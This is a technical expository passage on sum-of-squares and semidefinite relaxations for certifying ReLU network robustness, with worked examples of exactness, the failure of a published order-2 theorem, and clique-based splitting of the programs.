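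In wide layers, order 1 can give a much tighter bound than the triangle relaxation. Raghunathan and colleagues consider d inputs between −1 and 1 and m neurons with random weights of ±1, and maximise the sum of the outputs. At u = 0 the triangle relaxation allows every neuron an output of d/2, so its bound is at least md/2. For order 1, adding the ReLU equations over all neurons shows that the vector of outputs has length at most ‖W‖√d, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. This limits the bound on the sum to at most ‖W‖√(dm). For random signs, ‖W‖ is typically about √m + √d, so with 100 inputs and 100 neurons the order-1 bound is at most about 2,000, against at least 5,000 for the triangle relaxation. The true maximum is typically at least about 800, because the sum of the outputs is at least the sum of the pre-activations, and inputs of ±1 with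 suitably chosen signs make that sum about 800. As d and m grow together, the order-1 bound stays within a constant factor of the true maximum, while the triangle relaxation gets worse.

### When order 1 is exact

For one neuron, the picture shows precisely when the bound is exact. Let v lie between −a and b, where a and b are positive, and maximise x. The true maximum is b. The constraint (v + a)(b − v) ≥ 0 places **v** in the ball whose diameter runs from −a**e** to b**e**, and the relaxation maximises half the sum of the height and length of **v** over that ball. The vectors whose height and length add to 2b form a paraboloid that touches the ball at b**e** and has a radius of curvature of 2b there. The ball has radius (a + b)/2, so it stays inside the paraboloid exactly when a ≤ 3b. The relaxation then reaches its maximum at **v** = b**e**, and the bound is exact.

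If a is larger than 3b, the best **v** leans away from **e**. For v between −4 and 1, the order-1 bound on x is 25/24 instead of 1. Adding the redundant constraint x(1 − x) ≥ 0 lowers the bound to 1, because 1 − x = (1 − x)² + x(1 − x).

This is a case of the collinearity argument. A moment matrix has rank one exactly when all its vectors lie along **e**, and then it contains the monomials' values at a single true point. To prove exactness, one first chooses the best output vectors for given input vectors, then shows that the best input vectors lie along **e**. Azuma and Yamashita use this argument for single neurons. When the inputs form a box and the weight matrix is diagonal, each neuron has its own input, so they reduce the problem to single neurons, whose certificates add up.

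They also treat a ball of inputs, where order 1 can be exact for a whole layer. For example, on the unit disc with x₁ = max(u₁, 0) and x₂ = max(u₂, 0), order 1 gives the true maximum √2 for x₁ + x₂. But their theorem for the ball is too general as stated. For three neurons on the unit disc whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart, the true maximum of the sum of outputs is 1. Suppose instead that u is averaged over all directions on the unit circle and each output is set to v/2 + √2/4, where v is the neuron's pre-activation. Since v² has average ½, the ReLU equation holds on average for every neuron. The pre-activations add up to zero, so the sum of the outputs is 3√2/4, about 1.06.

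According to *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, a later paper that builds on this work, the exactness results of Azuma, Kim and Yamashita cover one-neuron networks and networks in which no two undecided neurons share an input. They don't cover the two-neuron example, because its neurons are both undecided and share an input.

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a different objective, the smallest change to an input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. For one neuron, Zhang shows precisely when the relaxation is exact. For example, if the target is 1 and the original input is −1, it is exact unless ½ ≤ ρ < 1. The proof rewrites the relaxation as a projection onto a hyperboloid, and the relaxation is exact when the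 nearest point lies on the hyperboloid's axis.

Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact for a whole layer under either of two conditions. The first is that the original output is already within ρ of the target, so no change is needed. The second is that ρ is small compared with the target's smallest coordinate and the original pre-activations are close enough to the target, with limits that depend on the weights. The second condition is restrictive because it forces every output within ρ of the target to be positive, so every neuron is active and the problem is convex even before the relaxation.

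Zhang's experiments suggest that exactness extends further for this objective. On a convolutional network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the relaxation produced a rank-one solution in 100% of tests using only the first layer and 0% of tests using two or more layers.

The robustness problem is harder than the problem with a target. It is the limit of that problem as the target recedes and ρ grows, so that the ball around the target becomes a half-space. In a test on a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, the relaxation was exact for ρ between 0.07 and 0.4 and for ρ above 60, but loose between 0.4 and 60. Even where it was loose, the input coordinates of its solution gave a valid adversarial example.

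### Errors that pass from layer to layer

Zhang explains the loss with a network that applies the ReLU twice. The second layer doesn't change the network's output, since ReLU(ReLU(v)) = ReLU(v), but it can make the relaxation looser. This is because the first neuron's output in the relaxation is a vector that may not be parallel to **e**, and the second neuron takes this vector as its pre-activation.

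A small example shows how loose the order-1 bound can be. Let v lie between −1 and 1, let x = max(v, 0) and y = max(x, 0), and take y − x as the specification. Its true value is always 0, but the order-1 bound is ½. To see where ½ comes from, let v be 1 or −1 with equal weight, and set x = v and y = (1 + x)/2. The network can't produce x = −1, but order 1 allows it here because the average of x is 0. The average of y − x is then ½.

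Adding the hidden bound 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 as x(1 − x) ≥ 0 lowers the bound to ⅛, with the certificate

⅛ − (y − x) = ½(½ + x − 2y)² + ½x(1 − x) − 2y(y − x).

The bound ⅛ is the best possible with these constraints, since x = v = ½ with weight ¾ and x = v = −½ with weight ¼, together with y = ¼ + x/2, give an average of ⅛. A verifier could avoid the error in this example by first checking that the second neuron is always active. This shortcut does not work for undecided neurons, which are common in the later layers of a trained network.

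Experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues show how much hidden bounds matter. They tested three MNIST classifiers, allowing each pixel to change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and were trained to minimise other robustness bounds, the first based on gradients and the second on linear programming. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained using adversarial attacks. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify. The last row gives the share on which an attack succeeded or the network was already wrong. No sound verifier can go below this share.

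| | Gradient-trained | LP-trained | Attack-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-1 relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Triangle relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | Not applicable |
| Attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |

The triangle relaxation did well only on the network trained for it. A typical input left about 20% of that network's hidden neurons undecided, compared with 75% for the gradient-trained network. The order-1 relaxation failed on more than 90% of images without the quadratic bounds on hidden outputs. It took about 25 minutes per image with those bounds, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program.

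Some of the uncertified images may have been vulnerable to stronger attacks, because the correct label's average lead after the attack was 1.2 on these images, compared with 4.5 on the images the relaxation could certify.

### Adding products of constraints

A verifier can also strengthen order 1 without raising the degree by adding products of the linear constraints. In the two-neuron network, x₁ − v₁ and x₂ − v₂ are both nonnegative, so their product is too. But the product is about −0.21 at both points of the false solution, so requiring its average to be nonnegative excludes that solution.

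The systematic version starts from a list of quantities that cannot be negative: the number 1, the output x of every neuron, the difference x − v, and the slack in every linear input constraint. For a true input, the matrix of all pairwise products from this list has the form BBᵀ, where B has no negative entries. Such matrices are called completely positive, and so are their averages over true inputs. In 2022 Brown and colleagues proved that the relaxation's optimal value equals the true one if the matrix is required to be completely positive instead of positive semidefinite. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) starts from this theorem.

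The theorem moves the difficulty of verification from the ReLUs into the condition on the matrix, since deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is itself NP-hard. A tractable substitute is to require the matrix to be doubly nonnegative, meaning positive semidefinite with no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix is doubly nonnegative, but the converse is false. Brown and colleagues found that leaving out the condition on the entries gave relative errors of 10² to 10⁴.

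In the language of certificates, the doubly nonnegative relaxation adds every pairwise product of linear constraints to the generators, and order 1 then gives each product a nonnegative constant. These are the simplest of the products in Schmüdgen's theorem. The two-neuron network has eight linear constraints and so 28 products. Its bound falls from 2.414 to √10 − 1, or about 2.162. With κ = √10/2, the certificate is

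√10 − 1 − x₁ − x₂ = (κ/2)(x₁ + x₂ − u₁ − 2/κ)² + (κ/2)(x₁ − x₂ − (1 + 1/κ)u₂)²
 + (κ/2)(1 − u₁²) + ((κ − 1)²/(2κ))(1 − u₂²)
 + (1 + u₂)(x₁ − v₁) + (1 − u₂)(x₂ − v₂)
 − κ[x₁(x₁ − v₁) + x₂(x₂ − v₂)].

The new terms are the two products in the third line. The bound is still not 2, and another false solution shows that no multipliers can improve it. Let u₁ be 1 with probability 3/√10 (about 0.95) and −1 otherwise, and let u₂ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of u₁. Set x₁ + x₂ = u₁ + 4/√10 and x₁ − x₂ = (1 + 2/√10)u₂. Then all 28 products have nonnegative averages, the ReLU equations hold on average, and the average of x₁ + x₂ is √10 − 1.

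The number of products grows quadratically with the number of linear constraints. A network with 500 inputs and 500 undecided ReLUs has 2,000 constraints and about two million products, so practical methods select some of them. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) adds such products step by step to a relaxation organised by layers. The share of certified cases rose from 35% to 70% on MNIST networks with about 1,000 neurons, and from 0% to 82% with about 10,000 neurons.

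Zhang and colleagues keep all the products but change the solver. They write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, and optimise over Y directly. This guarantees that the matrix is positive semidefinite and makes the number of unknowns proportional to the number of rows rather than to its square. But the problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum, which proves no bound on the network until someone shows that it is optimal for the whole relaxation.

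The proof of optimality consists of multipliers for which a certain matrix S satisfies SY = 0 and has no negative eigenvalue. S serves as the Gram matrix of s₀. For the 2018 relaxation, the multipliers at a solution are usually unique, so one can compute S and check it. In the doubly nonnegative relaxation, many products are zero at the solution, and many sets of multipliers are possible. The set that the solver returns may fail the test even when another would pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore search over all valid multipliers for those that maximise the smallest eigenvalue of S.

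The tests compared the method's results on random two-input networks with exact answers from integer programming. With one hidden layer of ten neurons, the method found the exact answer in 95% of cases. Over 100 random networks of each width and depth tested, the doubly nonnegative relaxation was exact in all but two cases. The two-column method reached its optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's width and depth. The search for multipliers never certified a wrong optimum, and in 0.075% of cases it ran out of time before certifying a correct one.

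These networks are very small, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained ones. The two-neuron network shows that small size alone does not guarantee exactness. The speed advantage is also incomplete. In a scaling test, the direct semidefinite program ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, while the time for the two-column method grew slowly. But the test allowed only a single input point, and the timing excluded the search for multipliers. That search is currently a semidefinite program as large as the one the method was meant to avoid, although it can stop once it finds any valid set.

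Another way to tighten order 1 is to split the input set and bound each part separately. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that splitting reduces the error of both the linear and the semidefinite relaxation. Lan, Brueckner and Lomuscio combine splitting with extra linear constraints built from eigenvectors and prove that the remaining gap can shrink to zero. In the two-neuron network, cutting the box at u₂ = 0 lowers the plain order-1 bound from 2.414 to about 2.19 on each half. Cutting it along the lines u₁ + u₂ = 0 and u₁ − u₂ = 0 instead fixes each neuron as active or inactive in each of the four parts, which makes the bound exact. Complete verifiers reach exact answers by the same kind of splitting, which has an exponential worst case.

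## When order 2 gives the exact answer

Order 1 can fail when as few as two neurons share their inputs. In July 2026, Azuma and colleagues published a theorem stating that order 2 is exact for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, provided the neurons share inputs only in limited ways. The geometric part of the proof is correct and useful, but the algebraic part contains an error, and for some networks that meet all the theorem's conditions, no order gives the exact answer.

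### Limits on how neurons share inputs

The theorem concerns a linear specification over a box of inputs, after the decided neurons are removed. The input-sharing graph has one vertex for each undecided neuron and an edge between two neurons if some input has a nonzero weight in both. It is a matching if every neuron has at most one edge, so that neurons occur alone or in pairs. This is a strong restriction because every two neurons in a fully connected layer share inputs, so the graph of such a layer is a matching only if at most two neurons are undecided.

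For each pair, split each pre-activation into a shared part, which comes from inputs that both neurons use, and a private part, which comes from the rest. The theorem has three conditions on a pair:

- **Shared rank at most 1.** The shared rank is the dimension spanned by the two neurons' weight vectors on the shared inputs. If it is at most 1, both neurons depend on the shared inputs through a single number t.
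- **Regularity.** Whatever values the shared inputs take, the private inputs can still make each pre-activation negative or positive. A pair that meets this condition and the one on shared rank is a regular rank-one edge.
- **The reduced-objective condition.** The specification can contain input terms, because always-active neurons are linear in the inputs. Within a pair, these terms may depend on the shared inputs only through t, and on the private inputs only through each neuron's private part.

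By the theorem, the order-2 bound is then exact, even if the certificate is a sum of separate certificates, one for each unpaired neuron and each pair.

### A four-input example

Azuma and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four inputs between −1 and 1 and four neurons:

x₁ = max(u₁/2 + u₂, 0),  x₂ = max(−u₁/2 + u₃, 0),
x₃ = max(u₄, 0),  x₄ = max(u₂ + 2, 0).

The specification is f = x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ + x₄. The fourth neuron is always active, so x₄ = u₂ + 2. Neurons 1 and 2 share u₁ with weights ½ and −½, so t = u₁ and the shared rank is 1. The shared input moves each neuron's pre-activation by at most ½ from zero, and its private input moves it by up to 1, so the edge is regular. After substituting for x₄, the only input term in f is u₂, which is the private part of neuron 1.

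The specification splits into pieces with no variables in common:

f = 2 + (u₂ + x₁ + 2x₂) − x₃.

The largest value of −x₃ is 0, which the constraint x₃ ≥ 0 certifies directly. For the pair, the best choice at any t is u₂ = u₃ = 1, which gives 1 + (1 + t/2) + 2(1 − t/2) = 4 − t/2. This is largest at t = −1, where it equals 9/2. The maximum of f is therefore 13/2, and the input (−1, 1, 1, −1) attains it.

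The triangle relaxation gives 7. It uses only the overall range of neuron 1's pre-activation, from −3/2 to 3/2, so it allows x₁ = 1 at this input, where the neuron's true output is ½.

### The convex hull of a pair

A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The proof therefore involves finding the linear inequalities that describe the hull of a pair.

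Fix t and let neuron 1's private input vary. The pre-activation v₁ then covers the interval from t/2 − 1 to t/2 + 1, which always contains 0 because the edge is regular. The hull of the ReLU's graph over this interval is a triangle. Its corners (v₁, x₁) are

(−3/2, 0), (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) at t = −1,
(−1/2, 0), (0, 0), (3/2, 3/2) at t = 1.

These two end slices determine the hull for all t. The ends of the interval move linearly with t, so any point on the flat part of the graph at an intermediate t is an average of two flat-part points, one from each end slice, with weights (1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2. Points on the sloping part are averages of sloping-part points in the same way.

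If a point satisfies each neuron's hull inequalities separately, then each neuron's coordinates are a weighted average of a point from its slice at t = −1 and a point from its slice at t = 1. The weights are the same for both neurons because they depend only on t, which the neurons share. At t = −1 and at t = 1, the private inputs are independent, so any behaviour of neuron 1 can occur together with any behaviour of neuron 2. The point therefore lies in the hull of the pair, and describing that hull requires no inequality that links x₁ and x₂ directly.

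Farkas' lemma then applies. It states that any linear inequality that holds on a nonempty set defined by linear inequalities is a combination of those inequalities with nonnegative multipliers, plus a nonnegative constant. In the example, the combination can be written as

9/2 − u₂ − x₁ − 2x₂ = 2(1 − t/2 − x₂) + (1 − u₂) + (1 + t/2 − x₁) + ½(1 + t).

Each term on the right is nonnegative and involves at most one neuron. For instance, x₁ ≤ 1 + t/2 holds because u₂ is at most 1.

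### A one-neuron inequality without a certificate

To turn this into a sum-of-squares proof, Azuma and colleagues need an order-2 certificate for each one-neuron inequality. They cite earlier exactness results for these certificates and apply them to any linear specification over any box of inputs. But for boxes, the result in the 2025 paper by Azuma, Kim and Yamashita requires a diagonal weight matrix, so each neuron has a single input. Neuron 1 has two inputs, t and u₂, so this result does not cover it, and the inequality x₁ ≤ 1 + t/2 has no certificate of any order.

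Suppose it had one. Along the line u₂ = 1, x₁ = v₁ = 1 + t/2, with t between −1 and 1, the left side of the identity is zero, so every term on the right must be zero too. Now differentiate both sides with respect to x₁, keeping the inputs fixed. A sum of squares that is zero at a point also has zero derivative there. The only terms that can contribute are therefore those of x₁ − v₁ and of the ReLU equation. If their multipliers are s and τ, then

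−1 = s + τ·(1 + t/2).

Along the line, s and τ are polynomials in t. The equation holds for infinitely many values of t, so it holds for every t, including values outside the input box. At t = −2 it gives s = −1, which is impossible because s is a sum of squares.

A multiple of the inequality does have a certificate. With U = 1 + t/2,

U²(U − x₁) = (U − x₁)²(U + x₁) + x₁²(U − v₁) − x₁²(x₁ − v₁).

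Here U − v₁ equals 1 − u₂, and U equals ½ + ½(1 + t), so every term fits within order 2. If the neuron had only its private input, U would be constant, and dividing by U² would give a certificate for the inequality itself. When U varies with t, the division leaves fractions instead of polynomials.

This gap in the proof makes the theorem false as stated. Suppose we keep only neurons 1 and 2, with their three inputs, and the specification is x₁ + x₂. All the theorem's conditions hold. The maximum is 2, since x₁ ≤ 1 + t/2 and x₂ ≤ 1 − t/2, and the network reaches it at u₂ = u₃ = 1 for every t. Differentiating with respect to x₁ along these maximisers gives the same contradiction, so no certificate of any order proves the bound 2.

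A relaxation's bound is an infimum, however, so certificates of one fixed order might still prove 2 + ε for every ε > 0. Suppose they did. Averaging both sides of each certificate over inputs drawn uniformly from the box, the ReLU equations contribute zero and the other terms are nonnegative, so the average of each term stays below a fixed number. A square times a constraint has a positive average unless it is zero on all of K. If it is zero on all of K, it is a combination of the ReLU equations within the degree limit, because all four on/off patterns of the two neurons occur on regions of positive volume. The certificates can therefore be chosen so that their coefficients stay bounded as ε shrinks, and their limit would be a certificate for 2. No such certificate exists, so the bound is above 2 at every order.

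### Why the four-input example is different

In the original example, the pair has only one maximiser, so the left side of the identity is positive on the rest of the line and the contradiction does not arise. Azuma and colleagues solved the order-2 program for the pair numerically with MOSEK, which reported an optimal solution. The two sides of the identity differed by at most 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ in any coefficient. This is good evidence that order 2 is exact here, but it is not a proof, because a bound very slightly above 13/2 could produce the same output.

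A theorem of Marshall, on which Nie builds, proves that some finite order is exact. Near the maximiser both neurons are active, and the gap between 9/2 and the pair's value is

2(1 − u₂) + 2(1 − u₃) + ½(1 + t).

This is a combination, with positive coefficients, of the input constraints that hold with equality at the maximiser. For a network with one hidden layer, Marshall's theorem guarantees an exact certificate if every maximiser is a corner of the input box, no undecided neuron has pre-activation zero there, and moving any input away from the corner lowers f at a nonzero rate. The theorem does not require the gradients of all the constraints to be independent, so ReLU encodings can satisfy its conditions. Neither this theorem nor the related one in *Convergence rates for the moment-SoS hierarchy* (2024) specifies the order.

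### Two neurons with shared rank 2

The two-neuron network that order 1 bounds by 2.414 has

x₁ = max(u₁ + u₂, 0),  x₂ = max(u₁ − u₂, 0),

and the maximum of x₁ + x₂ is 2. Its weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are not proportional, so the shared rank is 2, and neither neuron has a private input. The theorem's conditions exclude it.

Order 2 lowers the bound strictly below 2.414. In the false solution at order 1, the ReLU expression x₁(x₁ − u₁ − u₂) equals −½ at the input (1, 1) and ½ at (1, −1), which averages to zero. Order 2 also requires the product of this expression and u₂ to average to zero. That product is −½ at both points, so order 2 rules out the solution. No other solution reaches 2.414, because every square in the order-1 certificate must average to zero at an optimal solution, and this forces the same averages.

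But no finite order reaches 2. Suppose a certificate proved x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, and consider the maximiser u = (1, 1), where x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. The derivative of 2 − x₁ − x₂ with respect to x₂ is −1. On the other side of the identity, the ReLU equation has derivative 2x₂ − (u₁ − u₂), which is zero here. The only inequalities that involve x₂ are x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ − (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0, and each left side has derivative 1. So −1 would have to be the sum of two nonnegative multipliers, which is impossible.

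This violates the first-order optimality condition, which requires constraint gradients, with multipliers of the right sign, to balance the gradient of f at a maximiser. Nie proves that when this condition fails, no finite order is exact, provided each order's best bound has a certificate. The averaging argument shows that each best bound has one here, because all four on/off patterns again occur on regions of positive area. So the bound at every order is above 2, although the bounds converge to 2 by Putinar's theorem.

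The same obstacle arises whenever a neuron of the last hidden layer is exactly at its bend at a maximiser and f increases with that neuron's output. To first order, the constraints at the bend bound the output from below but not from above. The usual redundant bound x₂(2 − x₂) ≥ 0 does not help, because its left side also has a positive derivative at x₂ = 0.

With more layers, the lack of an exact certificate can do less harm. Take x = max(v, 0) and y = max(x, 0), the example in which order 1 only proves that y − x is at most ½. At x = y = 0 the derivative with respect to y again rules out a certificate for the true bound, 0. But with w = y − x, the following identity holds for every ε > 0:

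ε − w/2 = (2ε − w)²/(4ε) + (x + 4ε)²w/(32ε²) + xw²/(32ε²) − (1/(4ε) + x/(32ε²))·yw.

The last term is a multiple of the ReLU equation y(y − x) = 0, and the others use squares, w ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0. All the terms fit within order 2, so order 2 proves w ≤ 2ε for every ε, and its bound is exactly 0. However, the coefficients grow without limit as ε shrinks, which makes a nearly exact certificate hard to compute. The averaging argument does not apply because one pattern, x > 0 with y = 0, never occurs.

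### Supplying the missing inequalities

A verifier can repair both failures by adding linear inequalities to the constraints. In the two-neuron network, x₁ ≤ 1 + u₂ and x₂ ≤ 1 − u₂ hold at every input, and

2 − x₁ − x₂ = (1 + u₂ − x₁) + (1 − u₂ − x₂).

With these two inequalities among the generators, the exact bound has an order-1 certificate without squares, so linear programming can find it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes every inequality of this kind for a single ReLU whose inputs range over a box. Together, these inequalities define the exact convex hull of the neuron's graph, which can be arbitrarily tighter than the triangle relaxation. The resulting problem can be solved in polynomial time.

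| Specification | True maximum | Triangle relaxation | One-neuron hulls | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-input example | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5, numerically |
| x₁ + x₂ for the pair in that example | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | Above 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ for the two-neuron network | 2 | 3 | 2 | Above 2, below 2.414 |

For the networks in the theorem, the geometric half of the proof shows that the one-neuron hulls are always enough. If the generators include the inequalities that define these hulls, the Farkas combination is itself an order-1 certificate.

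Other networks need constraints that link several neurons. The triangle network adds up |uᵢ − uⱼ| over the three pairs of inputs, with each input between 0 and 1. Its true maximum is 2, but the one-neuron hulls give a bound of 3 because they allow all six ReLU outputs to be ½ when every input is ½. Order 1 with quadratic input constraints gives a bound of 3√3/2, about 2.598. In the vector picture of order 1, each |uᵢ − uⱼ| can be as large as the distance between the vectors for uᵢ and uⱼ. These vectors lie in a ball of radius ½, and the largest perimeter of a triangle in such a ball is 3√3/2.

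Splitting the inputs by the signs of the pre-activations, as complete verifiers do, avoids the problem altogether. For the two-neuron network, each of the four cases has a short certificate:

| Active neurons | Certificate for the bound 2 |
|---|---|
| Both | 2 − 2u₁ = 2(1 − u₁) |
| Only the first | 2 − u₁ − u₂ = (1 − u₁) + (1 − u₂) |
| Only the second | 2 − u₁ + u₂ = (1 − u₁) + (1 + u₂) |
| Neither | 2 = 2 |

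Each case is a linear program, and all linear programs are SOS-convex, meaning that their convexity has a sum-of-squares proof. *Finite convergence of the Moment-SOS hierarchy under hidden convexity* (2026) cites the result that the first relaxation is exact for every SOS-convex problem.

### Open cases

Azuma and colleagues leave open the graphs, with or without cycles, in which a neuron shares inputs with two or more others. They also leave open pairs with shared rank 2 or more. The two-neuron network shows that order 2 is not always exact for such pairs under the standard encoding. Their setting excludes networks with several hidden layers, because the outputs of one layer do not form a box of inputs for the next.

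We still need a condition that makes order 2 exact for matchings without extra constraints. The condition must restrict the specification as well as the graph, because for the pair in the four-input example, order 2 appears to be exact for u₂ + x₁ + 2x₂ but is not exact for x₁ + x₂. Requiring a single maximiser away from every neuron's bend would exclude the known failures, but Marshall's theorem then guarantees exactness only at some finite order, which may be higher than 2.

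## Splitting the program into smaller blocks

Under the theorem on order 2, a certificate can be a sum of smaller certificates, each for one neuron or a pair of neurons. Verifiers can use the same idea on networks the theorem doesn't cover, replacing one large matrix with many small ones. This saves memory, but at order 2 and above it can weaken the bound. For fully connected layers with many inputs, even the smaller matrices are too large.

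### Grouping the variables

Correlative sparsity means that most pairs of variables never occur together. The split uses a graph with one vertex for each variable, in which two variables are joined if they appear in the same constraint or in the same monomial of f. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and it is maximal if no other vertex can be added to it. The split relaxation has one moment matrix for each maximal clique, with rows indexed by the monomials in that clique's variables. Where two cliques overlap, their matrices share the moments of their common variables. In the corresponding certificate, every square and every multiplier uses the variables of a single clique.

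The triangle network, in its smallest encoding, has inputs u₁, u₂, u₃ and outputs x₁₂ = max(u₁ − u₂, 0), x₂₃ and x₃₁, with f = 2(x₁₂ + x₂₃ + x₃₁). Each ReLU joins its output to two inputs and joins those inputs to each other. The maximal cliques are {u₁, u₂, u₃}, {u₁, u₂, x₁₂}, {u₂, u₃, x₂₃} and {u₃, u₁, x₃₁}. At order 2, splitting by clique gives four matrices with 10 rows each instead of one with 28 rows, and reduces the number of moments from 210 to 95.

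The first clique is needed even though no constraint involves all three inputs. Without it, the bound is at least 3 at every order, although the true maximum is 2. To see this, let each pair of inputs be (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. Each of the three remaining cliques then has a genuine probability distribution, and these distributions agree on every shared variable because each input is 0 or 1 with probability ½. Every difference |uᵢ − uⱼ| equals 1, which no single choice of three inputs can achieve.

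The running intersection property rules out this failure. It requires an ordering of the cliques in which the variables that each clique shares with all the earlier ones lie together in a single earlier clique. Without {u₁, u₂, u₃}, the last pair shares one input with each of the other two, so the property fails. Chen and colleagues, in their work on Lipschitz constants, list four conditions under which the split bounds still converge to the true maximum:

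- f is a sum of polynomials that each use the variables of one clique;
- each constraint uses the variables of one clique;
- the cliques have the running intersection property;
- each clique has its own constraint bounding the sum of the squares of its variables.

In the limit, each clique has a true distribution, and overlapping cliques agree completely on the variables they share. The running intersection property then lets one build a joint distribution by sampling the first clique, then sampling the new variables of each later clique given the ones it shares with an earlier clique.

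The maximal cliques of a chordal graph have this property. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. If a network added up differences around a ring of four inputs, u₁ to u₄, the inputs would form a cycle with no chord. Adding an edge between u₁ and u₃ gives the cliques {u₁, u₂, u₃} and {u₁, u₃, u₄}. Any graph can be made chordal by adding edges, but finding the smallest possible cliques is NP-hard.

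### Why the split is free at order 1

Newton and Papachristodoulou base their method on a theorem about positive semidefinite matrices whose nonzero entries follow a chordal graph. Every such matrix is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that are each nonzero only on one clique. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1) belongs to the polynomial

a² + 2ab + 2b² + 2bc + c² = (a + b)² + (b + c)².

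The theorem can fail without the chords. The polynomial √2(a² + b² + c² + d²) + 2(ab + bc + cd − da) is never negative, and its graph is a cycle of four variables with no chords. Splitting it over the four edges would require four positive semidefinite 2×2 matrices, each with 1 or −1 off the diagonal. The diagonal of each such matrix sums to at least 2, so the four diagonals would sum to at least 8. The diagonal of the polynomial's matrix sums to only 4√2, about 5.66, so no such split exists.

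At order 1, a polynomial has only one Gram matrix, in which the entry for zᵢzⱼ is half the coefficient of that product. If two variables never occur together, their entry is already zero, so the theorem splits the full certificate without changing the bound.

The split program can still be slower, because overlapping matrices must agree on all their shared moments. In their sublevel hierarchy paper, Chen and colleagues bounded the maximum cut of a 100-vertex graph with 13 cliques of 37 to 88 vertices each. The split program took 139 seconds at order 1, while the program with a single matrix reached the same bound in 10 seconds.

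### What the split can lose at order 2

At order 2, a polynomial usually has many Gram matrices, and the split allows only those that break up along the cliques. For example, if two neurons with outputs x₁ and x₂ both compute max(t, 0), with t between −1 and 1, the specification x₁ − x₂ is always 0. The cliques are {t, x₁} and {t, x₂}, which have the running intersection property.

At order 1, the bound is ½ with or without the split. At order 2, the following distributions show that the split bound is at least 0.067:

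| Clique | Values of t | Average of t² | Average of t⁴ | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {t, x₁} | ±1 with total probability 0.096, ±0.284 otherwise | 0.169 | 0.102 | 0.176 |
| {t, x₂} | ±0.777 with total probability 0.280, 0 otherwise | 0.169 | 0.102 | 0.109 |

In both cliques, the ReLU outputs are true and the odd moments of t are zero. The cliques' distributions of t differ, but the order-2 relaxation compares only their moments up to degree 4, which are equal.

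Raising the order ω improves the bound slowly. A split certificate for the bound γ must contain a polynomial r(t) of degree at most 2ω with r(t) ≤ max(t, 0) ≤ r(t) + γ. Polynomials approximate the bend in the ReLU poorly, so γ shrinks only in proportion to 1/ω and is still above 0.01 at order 10.

Merging the cliques into {t, x₁, x₂} removes the error at order 2. With w = x₁ − x₂ and any a > 0,

(2x₁ − t)(a − w)² + (2x₂ − t)(a + w)² = 2a²(x₁ + x₂ − t) − 4aw + 2w²(x₁ + x₂ − t).

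The left side is a sum of squares times constraints, because 2x₁ − t = x₁ + (x₁ − t), and likewise for x₂. The last term is a multiple of the ReLU equations, because w(x₁ + x₂ − t) = x₁(x₁ − t) − x₂(x₂ − t). So 4aw² is at most 2a²(x₁ + x₂ − t). The triangle bound on each neuron gives x₁ + x₂ − t ≤ 1, so w² ≤ a/2 for every positive a. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the order-2 bound on w is 0.

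The slope constraint for this pair, −w² ≥ 0, gives the same bound at order 1. But it joins x₁ to x₂, so adding it also merges the cliques. Any constraint that links distant variables enlarges the cliques, and redundant constraints often link such variables.

### Layered networks

In a feed-forward network, each ReLU's constraints involve only its own output and the previous layer. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou, 2021) therefore treats the network as a chain whose cliques are pairs of neighbouring layers. For a network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of ten neurons, this reduces the largest order-2 matrix from 5,356 rows to 231, and the number of moments from about 5 million to 88,445. Each additional layer of ten neurons adds one clique of the same size, so the program grows linearly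 with depth.

A verifier can delete a neuron that is always inactive without breaking the chain. But replacing an always-active neuron with its affine formula puts the previous layer's variables into the next layer's constraints, which joins three layers into one clique. In a deep network, it can be better to keep that neuron as a variable.

The split does not reduce the effect of layer width. Two fully connected layers of w neurons form a clique of 2w variables, whose order-2 matrix has (w + 1)(2w + 1) rows. The last hidden layer is an exception because the specification is linear, so no constraint or monomial joins two of its neurons. In a network with one hidden layer and p inputs, each clique contains one neuron and all p inputs, and its order-2 matrix has C(p + 3, 2) rows.

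| Network | Variables in the largest clique | Rows of its order-2 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer of 500 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 inputs, ten hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 231 |
| 50 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 | 51 | 1,378 |
| Several hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 5,151 |
| 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 500 | 785 | 309,291 |

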